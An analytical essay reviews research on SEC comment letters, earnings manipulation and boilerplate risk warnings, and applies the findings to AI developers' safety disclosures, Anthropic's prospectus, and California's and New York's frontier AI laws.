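The best-designed study of accuracy, *The effect of enforcement transparency* (Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, 2019), compared SEC reviews from before and after the agency's 2004 decision to publish its review letters. The decision was unexpected, applied to all public companies, and did not change the accounting rules. Duro and colleagues collected letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013 and obtained the unpublished ones through Freedom of Information Act requests.

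To judge whether a review had made a company's reports more informative, they watched how investors reacted to its quarterly earnings. If analysts expect a profit of $1.00 a share and a company announces $1.10, the share price should rise. It will rise less if investors suspect that the extra ten cents came from creative accounting. Researchers estimate the strength of this reaction as *b* in the equation

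change in share price = *a* + *b* × earnings surprise

where *b* is called the earnings response coefficient. The price change covers only a short period around the announcement, so that other news has little time to interfere.

Duro and colleagues compared *b* in the 360 days after a review began with *b* in the 360 days before. They did this separately for public and private reviews and then took the difference:

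(change in *b* around public reviews) − (change in *b* around private reviews)

This comparison includes only companies that had received a letter, so it avoids comparing troubled companies with untroubled ones. The researchers report on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that *b* rose by about 10% after public reviews, so a surprise that would previously have moved the share price by 2% now moved it by 2.2%. They found no significant change after private reviews, and concluded that the letters had little effect on reporting until the SEC began publishing them.

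One reason publication makes such a difference is that investors can read both the SEC's question and the company's answer. A company that gets a private letter has to satisfy only the SEC staff. Dechow and colleagues give the example of the clothing retailer Urban Outfitters, whose published correspondence showed that it had refused an SEC request to report online sales separately from sales in its shops. Some investors took the refusal as a sign that the shops were doing badly. Hutton (2020) argues that openness also helps shareholders who sue, because they and the SEC then work from the same information and pursue more of the same companies.

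The effect was stronger at companies with more long-term institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, which have the money and patience to follow up. It was also stronger after more substantive letters. Both results fit the idea that companies were responding to investors.

Another possibility is that SEC staff worked harder once outsiders could see their work. Duro and colleagues couldn't settle this. After 2004 the SEC assigned more supervisors to each review, but the letters became shorter and covered fewer accounting topics. *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (2024) points out that publication could make reviewers more lenient if they wanted to avoid confrontations with companies. It also notes that people could already request the older letters.

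One weakness of the design is that all the private reviews took place before the public ones. In between, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which reviews became more frequent and executives could be imprisoned for certifying false accounts. If the act made companies take SEC letters more seriously, some of the 10% would be due to the act rather than publication.

The effect of publication is also surprising because hardly anyone reads the letters. Dechow and colleagues found that people download them about one-hundredth as often as a typical annual report. But a few readers may be enough if they can hurt the company. Ryans (2021), in *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters*, mentions that short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, used issues from SEC letters in public attacks on Green Mountain Coffee and the supplement seller Herbalife.

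Lenders, who can ask a borrower for information that isn't public, also react. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do SEC Comment Letters Provide Useful Information?*, banks charged higher interest on new loans to companies that were about to receive a comment letter, apparently because they had noticed some of the same problems. Rates on new loans rose further once the letter arrived and fell only slightly after the review closed. A company therefore has a financial reason to avoid a letter even if the SEC never punishes it.

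### Trust and accuracy

The earnings response coefficient measures how much investors trust a company's figures, and that trust could grow without the figures improving. Ryans gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. He sorted letters by several signs of importance, such as wording typical of letters sent to companies that later restated, the number of downloads, and the number of rounds of correspondence. Investors' reactions to earnings generally strengthened after letters that lacked these signs. The exception was that reactions also strengthened after letters whose publication made the share price fall.

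This is hard to reconcile with the finding that more substantive letters had the larger effect. Perhaps investors were reassured that SEC staff had reviewed the accounts and found only trivial problems. The company would then have gained credibility without changing much. The two studies also define an important letter differently, which could explain some of the conflict.

Duro and colleagues have other evidence that the accounts themselves improved. After public reviews, companies were less likely than those reviewed privately to issue reports that they later had to restate. They also relied less on discretionary accruals, accounting entries that depend heavily on managers' estimates, and wrote longer explanations. The fall in restatements is the most direct evidence of accuracy, although it covers only errors that someone discovered.

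Restatements can be a misleading measure of a review's effect over a short period, because a successful review can make them more common at first. Zhang, Tang and Qin, in *Comment Letters and Reporting Quality*, studied comment letters sent to Chinese companies from 2013 to 2020. Companies restated more in the year after a letter and less from the second year on, probably because they first corrected old mistakes and then made fewer new ones.

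Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to companies' fear of being sued. The pattern was stronger at companies with weaker auditors and less transparent information. Reviews may therefore do more good where other checks are poor, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety reports because most have no auditor. However, all the companies in the study had auditors, and the SEC's Chinese counterparts work under a different legal system.

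### Manipulating the business instead of the accounts

Managers can inflate reported profit by changing an accounting estimate or by changing how the business is run. If a company has set aside $10 million for customer refunds and cuts the estimate to $6 million, its profit rises by $4 million, although nothing in the business has changed. A manager can also postpone a research project until the next financial year, or run a factory faster than its goods are selling, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and makes each sale look more profitable. Investors may lose more from these changes to the business than from a doctored estimate, because the company has actually given up research or filled a warehouse with goods it can't sell.

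An SEC reviewer can ask how the company arrived at its $6 million estimate. Reviewers rarely ask why it postponed a research project, because the SEC doesn't judge business decisions. The postponement is also generally legal if the accounts report the spending correctly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore predicted that a company would respond to a letter from the SEC by manipulating its estimates less and its operations more.

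To test this, they had to measure manipulation that managers don't admit to. They estimated what accruals, production costs, cash flow and spending on items such as research and advertising would be normal for a company with similar finances in the same industry, and treated the difference from the actual figures as manipulation. This method is rough because it would count a company that cut its advertising for a good reason as a manipulator.

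The 2015 version examined companies that had received a letter in one year but none in the two years before or after. It matched each with a company whose assets were within 10% of its own, because size strongly affects how often the SEC reviews a company. In the two years after a letter, manipulation of estimates fell and manipulation of operations rose, relative to the matched companies. The statistical support was weak. If letters had no effect, chance alone would produce differences this large about 8% or 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

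Cunningham and colleagues published the final version in 2020, matching companies on other characteristics as well as size. They again found that companies switched from manipulating estimates to manipulating operations after receiving a letter. The total amount of manipulation did not change significantly. They could have missed a small net reduction, but they found no sign that companies had become much more honest overall.

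Only comments about estimates and accruals produced the switch, while comments about which line of the accounts an item belonged on did not. *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports an earlier test in which letters from SEC lawyers, or letters that asked only about matters such as risk factors, had no significant effect on either kind of manipulation. Knowing that the SEC was watching didn't change how managers behaved unless its staff asked about the thing they were doing.

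Companies with a high share of institutional investors switched less. These investors can see from the accounts that a company has cut its research budget, and unlike SEC staff, they are free to object to the cut as a bad decision.

### Paying more tax for a year

Kubick and three co-authors (2016) found what looks like a clear improvement in conduct. They studied 2,820 SEC letters, 845 of which asked about taxes. They compared 479 companies that had received a tax letter with 479 similar companies that had received a letter about something else. Since both groups had received letters, general nervousness about the SEC could not explain a difference between them. According to the American Accounting Association's *The aim of SEC comment letters on taxes is to improve info*, the companies with tax letters paid about 1.5 percentage points more of their profit in tax the following year. That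 was an increase of about 5% on an average rate of nearly 30%, and it came to $3 billion in total. Letters on other topics had no significant effect on taxes.

Staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often read company filings on the SEC's website, and companies seem to assume that IRS staff read the letters too. The IRS can audit a company and demand more tax, so a published answer about a tax scheme could be expensive, even though the SEC doesn't collect taxes and wasn't trying to raise them. Companies also set aside more for taxes after at least two others in their industry had received tax letters.

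Some of the increase in tax rates may have happened without the SEC's letters, because an unusually low rate often returns to normal. A company with a tax rate ten percentage points lower than another's was 4.8% more likely to get a tax letter from the SEC. Kubick and his co-authors matched companies on many characteristics to reduce this problem, but they could not rule out that SEC staff had noticed something missing from the data.

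In the second and third years, taxes fell back to about where they had been before the letter. The researchers guessed that companies had found other ways to avoid tax.

Ping, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conforming Tax Avoidance and SEC Tax-Related Comment Letters*, looked for those other ways of avoiding tax. The most familiar kind of tax avoidance lowers the profit a company reports to the tax authorities but not the profit it reports to investors, which leaves a gap that can attract attention. A company can avoid the gap by lowering both figures, for example by delaying a sale from December to January. The drawback for managers is that investors see a lower profit, but this method needs no disputed reading of tax law and is harder for an auditor to spot.

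After a tax letter, companies relied less on tax avoidance that leaves a gap between their taxable profits and the profits they report to investors, and more on tax avoidance that lowers both. Their total tax avoidance did not change significantly. Ping and colleagues found no sign that these companies were already switching in the two years before the letter, which makes it more likely that the letter caused the switch. The companies that cut back most on the first kind also seemed to account for most of the increase in the second. Companies under more pressure from investors to report high profits didn't switch, presumably because doing so would have lowered their reported profits.

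Like the managers in *The Switch Up*, these companies turned to ordinary business decisions about when to sell and what to spend, which SEC staff seldom question. The two tax studies' results differ slightly. Kubick and his co-authors found a real increase in the first year, while Ping and colleagues found no overall change. The studies measure tax avoidance differently, and the earlier study's measure misses sales that companies delay to save tax.

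### Executive pay and insider sales

Executive pay is a more hopeful case. After SEC staff sent letters questioning how companies had described their chief executives' pay, some companies tied the pay itself more closely to performance, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of SEC Comment Letters on Compensation Contract Efficiency* (2023). The researchers think companies did this because they expected trouble from shareholders and others once the letters became public. Shareholders at American companies can easily show their displeasure in a regular advisory vote on executive pay. Letters that were more likely to improve the description of pay were also more likely to change the pay itself.

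Some executives respond to an SEC letter by selling shares. They know what the SEC has asked long before the public does, because the agency publishes the correspondence only some weeks after a review closes. Dechow and colleagues studied letters that questioned how a company recorded revenue, about a fifth of letters on annual reports. In the five days before publication, insider sales were about 70% above normal, and about 200% above normal at the companies that short sellers were betting against most heavily.

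Share prices barely moved on the day a letter was published, so insiders who sold just before publication instead of just after saved an average of only about $6,200. Prices then drifted down, by about 1% where insiders had sold and about 5% at the companies with the most short selling. If investors had reacted at once, insiders at those companies would have avoided an average loss of more than $136,000. The pattern suggests that executives thought the letters mattered, though it doesn't prove that any particular executive broke the law. It also shows a drawback of delay, since the people who run a company can act on a letter before the SEC publishes it and outsiders can't.

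### What this predicts for AI developers

The SEC's experience suggests that if a regulator privately questions an AI developer about its safety report, the next report will be clearer and longer, but it gives less reason to expect safer development. Publishing the exchange should help, but only if some readers can penalize the developer for a bad answer. Large shareholders, short sellers and the IRS could do this to companies that received the SEC's letters. A biologist who reads that a developer dodged a question about weapons testing can complain publicly but has no such power. Business customers, insurers and other regulators would have more leverage. The regulator would also have to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, which would leave these readers with less information to act on.

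A regulator should also expect developers to fix what it asks about and shift the problem elsewhere. If it asks why a developer ran so few tests on a model before selling access to it, the developer could test that model thoroughly but put off testing a more capable one that only its staff use. The developer might also say less in its other disclosures. After SEC reviewers began to cite what executives had said on conference calls with investors, companies said less on later calls, according to *The SECs Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure*.

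Cunningham and colleagues could detect the switch in earnings manipulation because public companies report their production costs, cash flow and research spending every year, whether or not the SEC has asked about them. AI developers publish no comparable standard figures on safety. If a developer responded to a regulator's questions by moving its risks to a model the regulator hadn't asked about, outsiders would probably not notice.

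## Does disclosure review encourage vague writing?

Companies usually change their documents after SEC staff write to them, but the new text can be longer without being more informative. Research on this, most of it about the risk factors in prospectuses and annual reports, suggests that vague warnings cause companies less trouble than specific ones, mainly because judges accept them. SEC reviewers seem to have less influence. They often ask for more detail, but they are slightly less likely to question warnings that resemble those of a company's competitors.

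Suppose an AI developer writes that its new model refused 98% of requests for help with making a weapon. If an employee later leaks a test in which the model refused only 60%, anyone can show that the statement was false. But the leak would not contradict a statement that the developer's models "may not always refuse harmful requests". A law that punishes false statements without requiring precise ones therefore gives the developer a reason to write the vaguer statement.

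American securities law does tell companies to be specific. Under the safe harbor in a 1995 law, shareholders generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company published "meaningful cautionary statements" with it. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, quote the report in which members of Congress explained that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". In 2005 the SEC required risk factors in most companies' annual reports and told companies to avoid warnings that could apply to any company.

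Complaints about boilerplate continued, and in 2020 the SEC tried again with a new rule. A company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages and put risks that apply to any investment at the end, under their own heading (Papa, Rossi and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of a risk Securities Exchange Commission comment letter*). According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023), large companies still listed almost 32 risk factors on average three years later, and these could be made less generic.

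### What readers can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument implying that companies should gain nothing by being vague. Suppose five AI developers score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on the same safety test. Customers know that every developer has a score, but not what it is. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer scored the average, 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 gain by publishing. Customers then assume that the other three scored 30, their average, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The developer with 30 follows for the same reason, and customers can work out that the one still silent scored worst.

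A vague statement does no better than silence. If a developer reveals only that it scored above 20, customers wonder why it didn't give the figure and assume 30, the lowest score that fits. Economists call this process unraveling. It needs no regulator except to punish lies, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Customers know that the company has the information.
- The company can stay silent but can't lie.
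- Publishing costs the company nothing.
- Customers notice what is missing and agree on which results are good.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that a developer has run the test with probability *p*, and that one that hasn't run it can't prove this. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score. If customers assume that silent developers would score *t* on average, a developer with a score above *t* publishes it and one with a lower score hides it. For the customers' assumption to be correct, *t* must satisfy

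*t* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)]

The first term on top represents developers with no score, who would average 50. The second represents those hiding a score below *t*, who average *t*/2. The solution is

*t* = 100√(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that a developer has run the test (*p*) | Scores that developers hide |
|---|---|
| 50% | below 41 |
| 75% | below 33 |
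| 90% | below 24 |
| 99% | below 9 |
| 100% | none |

If customers think that three in four developers have run the test, they will treat a developer that scored 5 and stays silent as if it had scored 33. Unraveling is complete only if customers are certain that every developer has a score.

Risk warnings are closer to Dye's case than to Grossman and Milgrom's, because outsiders seldom know whether a developer has found dangerous behavior in a model. A developer might warn that its models "may behave in unexpected ways" whether it found nothing or something alarming. A regulator could make silence more revealing by requiring every developer to run a particular test, because readers would then know that a result exists.

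### What judges and SEC staff object to

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) tested whether companies benefit from vague warnings. It separated three qualities often lumped together as boilerplate: length, non-specificity and standardization. Length is a disclosure's word count relative to that of the company's most similar competitor. Non-specific text contains few names, numbers or dates. Standardized text relies on three-word phrases common in the company's industry.

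Their 2018 working paper covers 144 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading forecasts and the judge ruled on whether its warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to find fault with longer or less specific warnings. Moving from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up the range lowered the chance of an unfavorable ruling by 7.6% for length and 13.7% for lack of specificity. The result for length was weaker when the researchers controlled for the warnings' topics. Standardized wording made no clear difference.

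The judges' opinions help explain this. When judges found warnings inadequate, they most often said the company had left out an important risk, and a broad warning leaves out less. One judge, dismissing a case against Motorola, noted with approval that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to wording that an appeals court had already approved.

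For SEC reviews, the researchers examined 33,725 annual reports, of which 1,607 drew a letter about risk factors. Here the same move up the range of standardized wording lowered the chance of a letter by about 0.5%, while length made no difference. If that means half a percentage point, as it usually does in this kind of calculation, the drop is about a tenth of the overall 4.8% rate. Only wording common within a company's own industry had this effect, not wording common across all industries. SEC staff specialize by industry, so they may judge a company's warnings against those they are used to reading.

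Yet the researchers also read 200 of the SEC's letters and found that staff complained most often about a lack of specificity, even though they are less likely to write to a company that uses standard text. Staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 of the letters and to remove one in only seven.

Cazier and colleagues point out that their findings are correlations, and companies with vaguer warnings may have done something else better. The court results also cover only companies that shareholders had sued, so they leave out any company whose specific warning discouraged a lawsuit. This omission matters because *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a study of share offerings, concludes that boilerplate can lose a company money and attract lawsuits. Both findings could be right if vague warnings bring more lawsuits but help the company win them.

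According to the 2019 study, companies still use boilerplate because it saves them from producing information. A company can hide something sensitive or skip some of the work of identifying its risks. An AI developer that warns of "unforeseen capabilities" may be concealing a test result, or may not have run the test.

The SEC effect is small, but it could be larger for AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a reviewer would have few safety documents to compare. If the first documents are vague, they could become the standard for the rest.

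### Before and after warnings became compulsory

Nelson and Pritchard's results at first seem to contradict the idea that fear of lawsuits makes companies vague. They estimated companies' risk of a shareholder fraud lawsuit, then followed 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies from 1996 to 2010. Disclosing risk factors in annual reports was voluntary for roughly the first ten years, though it helped a company qualify for the safe harbor.

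To see how much companies copied from one year to the next, they broke each text into overlapping three-word phrases and calculated

resemblance = phrases in both texts / phrases in either text

On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, warnings by two different companies typically scored about 0.02. A company's warnings in successive years scored about 0.61 if it faced a high risk of lawsuits and 0.77 if the risk was low. Both groups copied heavily from their earlier warnings, but the high-risk group copied less. While warnings were voluntary, the high-risk companies also wrote more and used more readable language.

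The 2005 requirement mainly affected companies that had been disclosing little. The typical low-risk company had never written more than 600 words of warnings in a year, and its section became much longer and easier to read. High-risk companies had already been expanding theirs, and their median length rose from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. Before the requirement, longer warnings predicted later swings in share price better for high-risk companies than for low-risk ones. Afterward there was no significant difference between the groups.

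A disclosure requirement can therefore improve the worst documents, which is encouraging for AI safety reports. However, after rewriting their warnings in 2005, low-risk companies were soon copying as much as before. A regulator that wants current information may have to ask for it every year.

These findings don't show that lawsuits make companies more specific, because Nelson and Pritchard measured how long and readable the warnings were and how much of them was copied. A company that changes "we may suffer a cyberattack" to "hackers could harm our business" has updated its text and kept it readable, but has told readers nothing new. Their results are consistent with those of Cazier and colleagues if companies that fear lawsuits write long, readable, newly worded warnings that still commit them to very little.

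### What specific wording is worth

Investors seem to use specific warnings. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific a company's risk factors were by counting the names of people, places and organizations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times, then dividing by the total number of words. "Amazon stores our customers' data in Virginia" would score higher than "a supplier stores our customers' data". To check the measure, they had accounting students rate samples by hand. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the measure, a reasonable but far from perfect match.

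They applied the measure to annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. When a filing's risk factors were more specific, the company's share price moved more and investors traded more in the three days around the filing. As a check, they paired each company's 2006 score with its share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required companies to disclose risk factors, and found no link. This makes it less likely that companies with more specific risk factors just have more volatile shares around filing dates, whatever their filings say.

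Specific warnings also helped professional analysts. Since 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to estimate what a share would be worth if things went well and if they went badly. A wide gap between the two estimates should mean the price is likely to end up far from the analyst's main forecast. Hope and colleagues found that this relationship held only for companies with the most specific warnings.

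A company may still see little reason to provide specific warnings. The researchers measured the size of price changes but not their direction, so a specific warning might hurt a company as easily as help it. However, *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* describes experiments in which people were more willing to invest when a warning about the causes of a risk was specific, because the danger seemed easier to understand.

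Competitors also read the warnings, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent heavily on research, and so had more secrets to protect, wrote less specifically. Investors reacted more strongly to specific warnings only when the company spent little on research. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research, so they probably have more reason to be vague, and there is less evidence that investors would reward them for being specific.

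### Asking for more detail

SEC staff can push a company to be more specific by questioning a particular sentence. One reviewer told Eagle Materials that a warning about its pension fund was "too broad and generic", and that he could not see why the risk would be unique to the company. Hope and colleagues cite the exchange as an example of the SEC's campaign against boilerplate after the 2008 financial crisis.

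Thomas Calderon and Lei Gao found that companies' cybersecurity warnings had become longer, clearer and more readable a year after the companies received an SEC letter about them, according to a summary by Papa and colleagues. *Responses to SEC comment letters on cybersecurity disclosures* (Wang, Yen and Yoon, 2022) compared the recipients of 52 such letters between 2011 and 2019 with similar companies that received none. It also found that companies changed their text as the SEC had asked.

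Longer warnings are not always more useful. Papa and colleagues compared 208 companies that had received a letter about risk factors with 197 similar ones that had not. They report that the risk-factor section grew by almost 10% after a letter and by about 8% at the companies without one. After adjusting for that growth and other differences, they attribute about 290 extra words to the letter, in a section that had averaged more than 8,000. Analysts' profit forecasts became more accurate after a letter, but the change in length didn't explain the improvement. The researchers suspect the added text was too generic to help.

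Companies also have legitimate reasons to resist giving details. Wang and colleagues found that share prices fell around the time companies replied to the SEC. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 52 letters, and the replies weren't public yet, so investors may have been reacting to something else. An earlier version of the study raises the possibility that describing a company's defenses in detail could help hackers. Details of an AI model's safeguards could similarly help people misuse it.

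### Warning of something that has already happened

A vague warning can mislead after the harm it describes has happened. "Hackers could steal our data" is still true after a theft, but most readers would take it to mean that none has happened. *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?* (Chen, Henry and Jiang, 2022) presents evidence that the warnings companies revise after a data breach are informative. The SEC has taken action against companies that it thought had revised their warnings too little.

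In October 2024, it announced settlements with four technology companies. All were customers of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Orion had carried malicious code, probably planted by Russian intelligence, to thousands of organizations in 2020. The SEC alleged that each had misled investors about its own breach:

- **Unisys** described the risk of an attack as hypothetical, although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. It paid $4 million.
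- **Avaya** told investors that the hackers had reached a limited number of emails, but not that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage. It paid $1 million.
- **Check Point** knew of the intrusion but described the danger in generic terms. It paid $995,000.
- **Mimecast** disclosed a breach but left out what kind of code the hackers had stolen and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had reached. It paid $990,000.

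The companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The SEC faulted Unisys and Check Point for being vague. Avaya and Mimecast had published some details, and the SEC objected that they had left others out. A cautious lawyer might conclude from the Avaya and Mimecast cases that it is safer to give no details.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. One of their objections, described in JD Supra's *Dissenting Commissioners Criticize SEC’s Latest Cybersecurity Disclosure Cases*, was to the SEC faulting a company for not disclosing that a foreign government was probably behind the attack. The dissenters doubted that investors cared who the attacker was, and pointed out that the SEC had earlier told companies to focus on an incident's effects. They also feared that companies would protect themselves by filling their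 risk factors with trivial incidents. This would make the text more specific but no more useful.

The SEC had also sued SolarWinds itself and Timothy Brown, its head of information security, in October 2023. It argued, among other things, that the company's risk factors were too generic for a business that knew its security was poor. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including that claim. He thought the warnings were stark enough to alert investors and noted that more detailed ones could help attackers or mislead investors.

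The judge let the SEC pursue one main claim, which concerned SolarWinds' more specific statements. A security statement on the company's website made definite claims about matters such as its passwords and its control over who could access its systems, and the SEC had internal documents that seemed to contradict them. In November 2025, the SEC dropped what was left of the case and cannot sue again over the same claims. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. By then, the two dissenters were in the majority at the agency.

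A company that writes a broad, alarming warning now has little reason to fear the SEC. Shareholders can still sue, and some judges take their side. In 2023, the federal appeals court for California and other western states let shareholders proceed with a suit against Facebook. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. According to *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), courts remain split on when a company must reveal that a risk has already come true.

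Companies are left mostly with a reason not to describe past events as mere possibilities. They can often avoid doing so in a few words, by writing that something "has happened and may happen again" without saying when, how often or how badly.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first sale of shares on October 26, 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic's risk factors section contains about 69,800 words. Meta's had about 15,600 when it first sold shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

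A fairer test of vagueness than length alone is whether another developer could have written each passage of the section and whether anyone could prove it false. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes three passages that differ on these points.

In the passage that attracted the most attention, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is extraordinary for a prospectus, but it is standard wording by the test, because any frontier developer could print it and it would be false only if nobody had raised such concerns. It also gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

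In the second passage, Anthropic writes that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This is partly specific, because Anthropic admits that the safeguards have failed. A lawyer would also recommend this kind of wording after the Facebook case, since nobody can accuse Anthropic of presenting the failures as hypothetical. But readers can't tell even roughly how often users have got past the safeguards.

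The third passage is the most specific. Anthropic states that its "most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The claim is about existing products, and someone with the company's test results could check it. Many companies could not truthfully write it. But the sentence doesn't name a model or a test, and Anthropic could defend a wide range of results as "meaningful".

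All three passages would score zero on Hope and colleagues' measure, because they contain no names, numbers or dates. That score is too harsh for the third passage, because its admission matters more than most names would. But the measure does identify what is missing. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code, but investors would have learned more from a percentage.

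Critics have objected to the section for different reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the section mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it downplays the danger "quite a lot". The first passage supports him, since "concerns have been raised" doesn't state what Anthropic itself believes. He also thinks most prospectuses are boilerplate that nobody will read, but that some parts still matter.

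Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, is less concerned with how strong the warnings are than with whom they are for. The prospectus treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products might do to everyone else, such as workers who rely on AI losing their skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. He has an interest in this proposal because he runs a register of AI harms that could supply the statement's contents, but he is right that a prospectus is written for investors.

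Anthropic has good reasons to warn broadly. People who buy newly issued shares can sue if the prospectus left out a material fact, without having to show that the company meant to deceive them. The 1995 safe harbor does not cover a company's first share offering, so Anthropic would have to rely on an older doctrine under which judges dismiss complaints about forecasts that came with sufficient warnings. The law firm Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* explains that warnings that would apply to any company don't provide enough protection. But adding a warning costs almost nothing, and it could be very expensive to leave out a risk that comes true. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic even warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

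Apart from lawsuits, companies also have a reason to warn broadly, because nobody knows how an AI catastrophe would happen and a detailed scenario could make readers overlook the others. These arguments justify general warnings about many future risks, but they don't explain why a company can't give figures for what has already happened. Anthropic could, for example, publish the number of times users have got past Claude's safeguards and leave out how they did it.

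An AI safety regulator could require that count from every developer each year, without having to show that the count matters to investors. A developer that left it out would break the rule, and one that made up a number would be making a false statement that someone could disprove.

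## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and who checks it?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to describe how they manage their models' worst risks. None of these laws requires a yearly count of how often users get past a model's safeguards. The American laws let each developer choose its own tests and standards, but forbid it to break its own rules or mislead people about them. The laws differ most in what officials can do with the documents. European officials can demand evidence and make a developer withdraw a model, while California's law gives officials no express power to ask a follow-up question.

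### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

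The law concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices, the loss that SEC reviewers care about most, doesn't count as damage.

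A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its policy for managing these risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it could arguably cover outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any.

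Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must cover little more than the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Many developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and safeguards. A system card counts as the report if it includes the required information.

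Developers use some models only internally. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

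SB 53 also bans statements that are materially false or misleading. For every frontier developer, the ban covers what it says about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose and about its handling of that risk. For large developers, it also covers what they say about following their frameworks. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, must publish a report with each model but can't be fined if it doesn't.

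### Models below the threshold

Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a developer used, and the total may not reliably indicate how capable a model is. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, since a broad definition of frontier AI burdens developers of fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous models.

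SB 53's definition of a frontier model could prove too narrow. If a developer found a more efficient way to train models, it might build a highly capable one with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The law wouldn't require a report on that model, and its ban on misleading statements might not cover a false claim about it, because the ban refers to frontier models.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Lawmakers told it to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

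### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and much of the same wording. But a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, which gives officials a better basis for objecting to a vague framework. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

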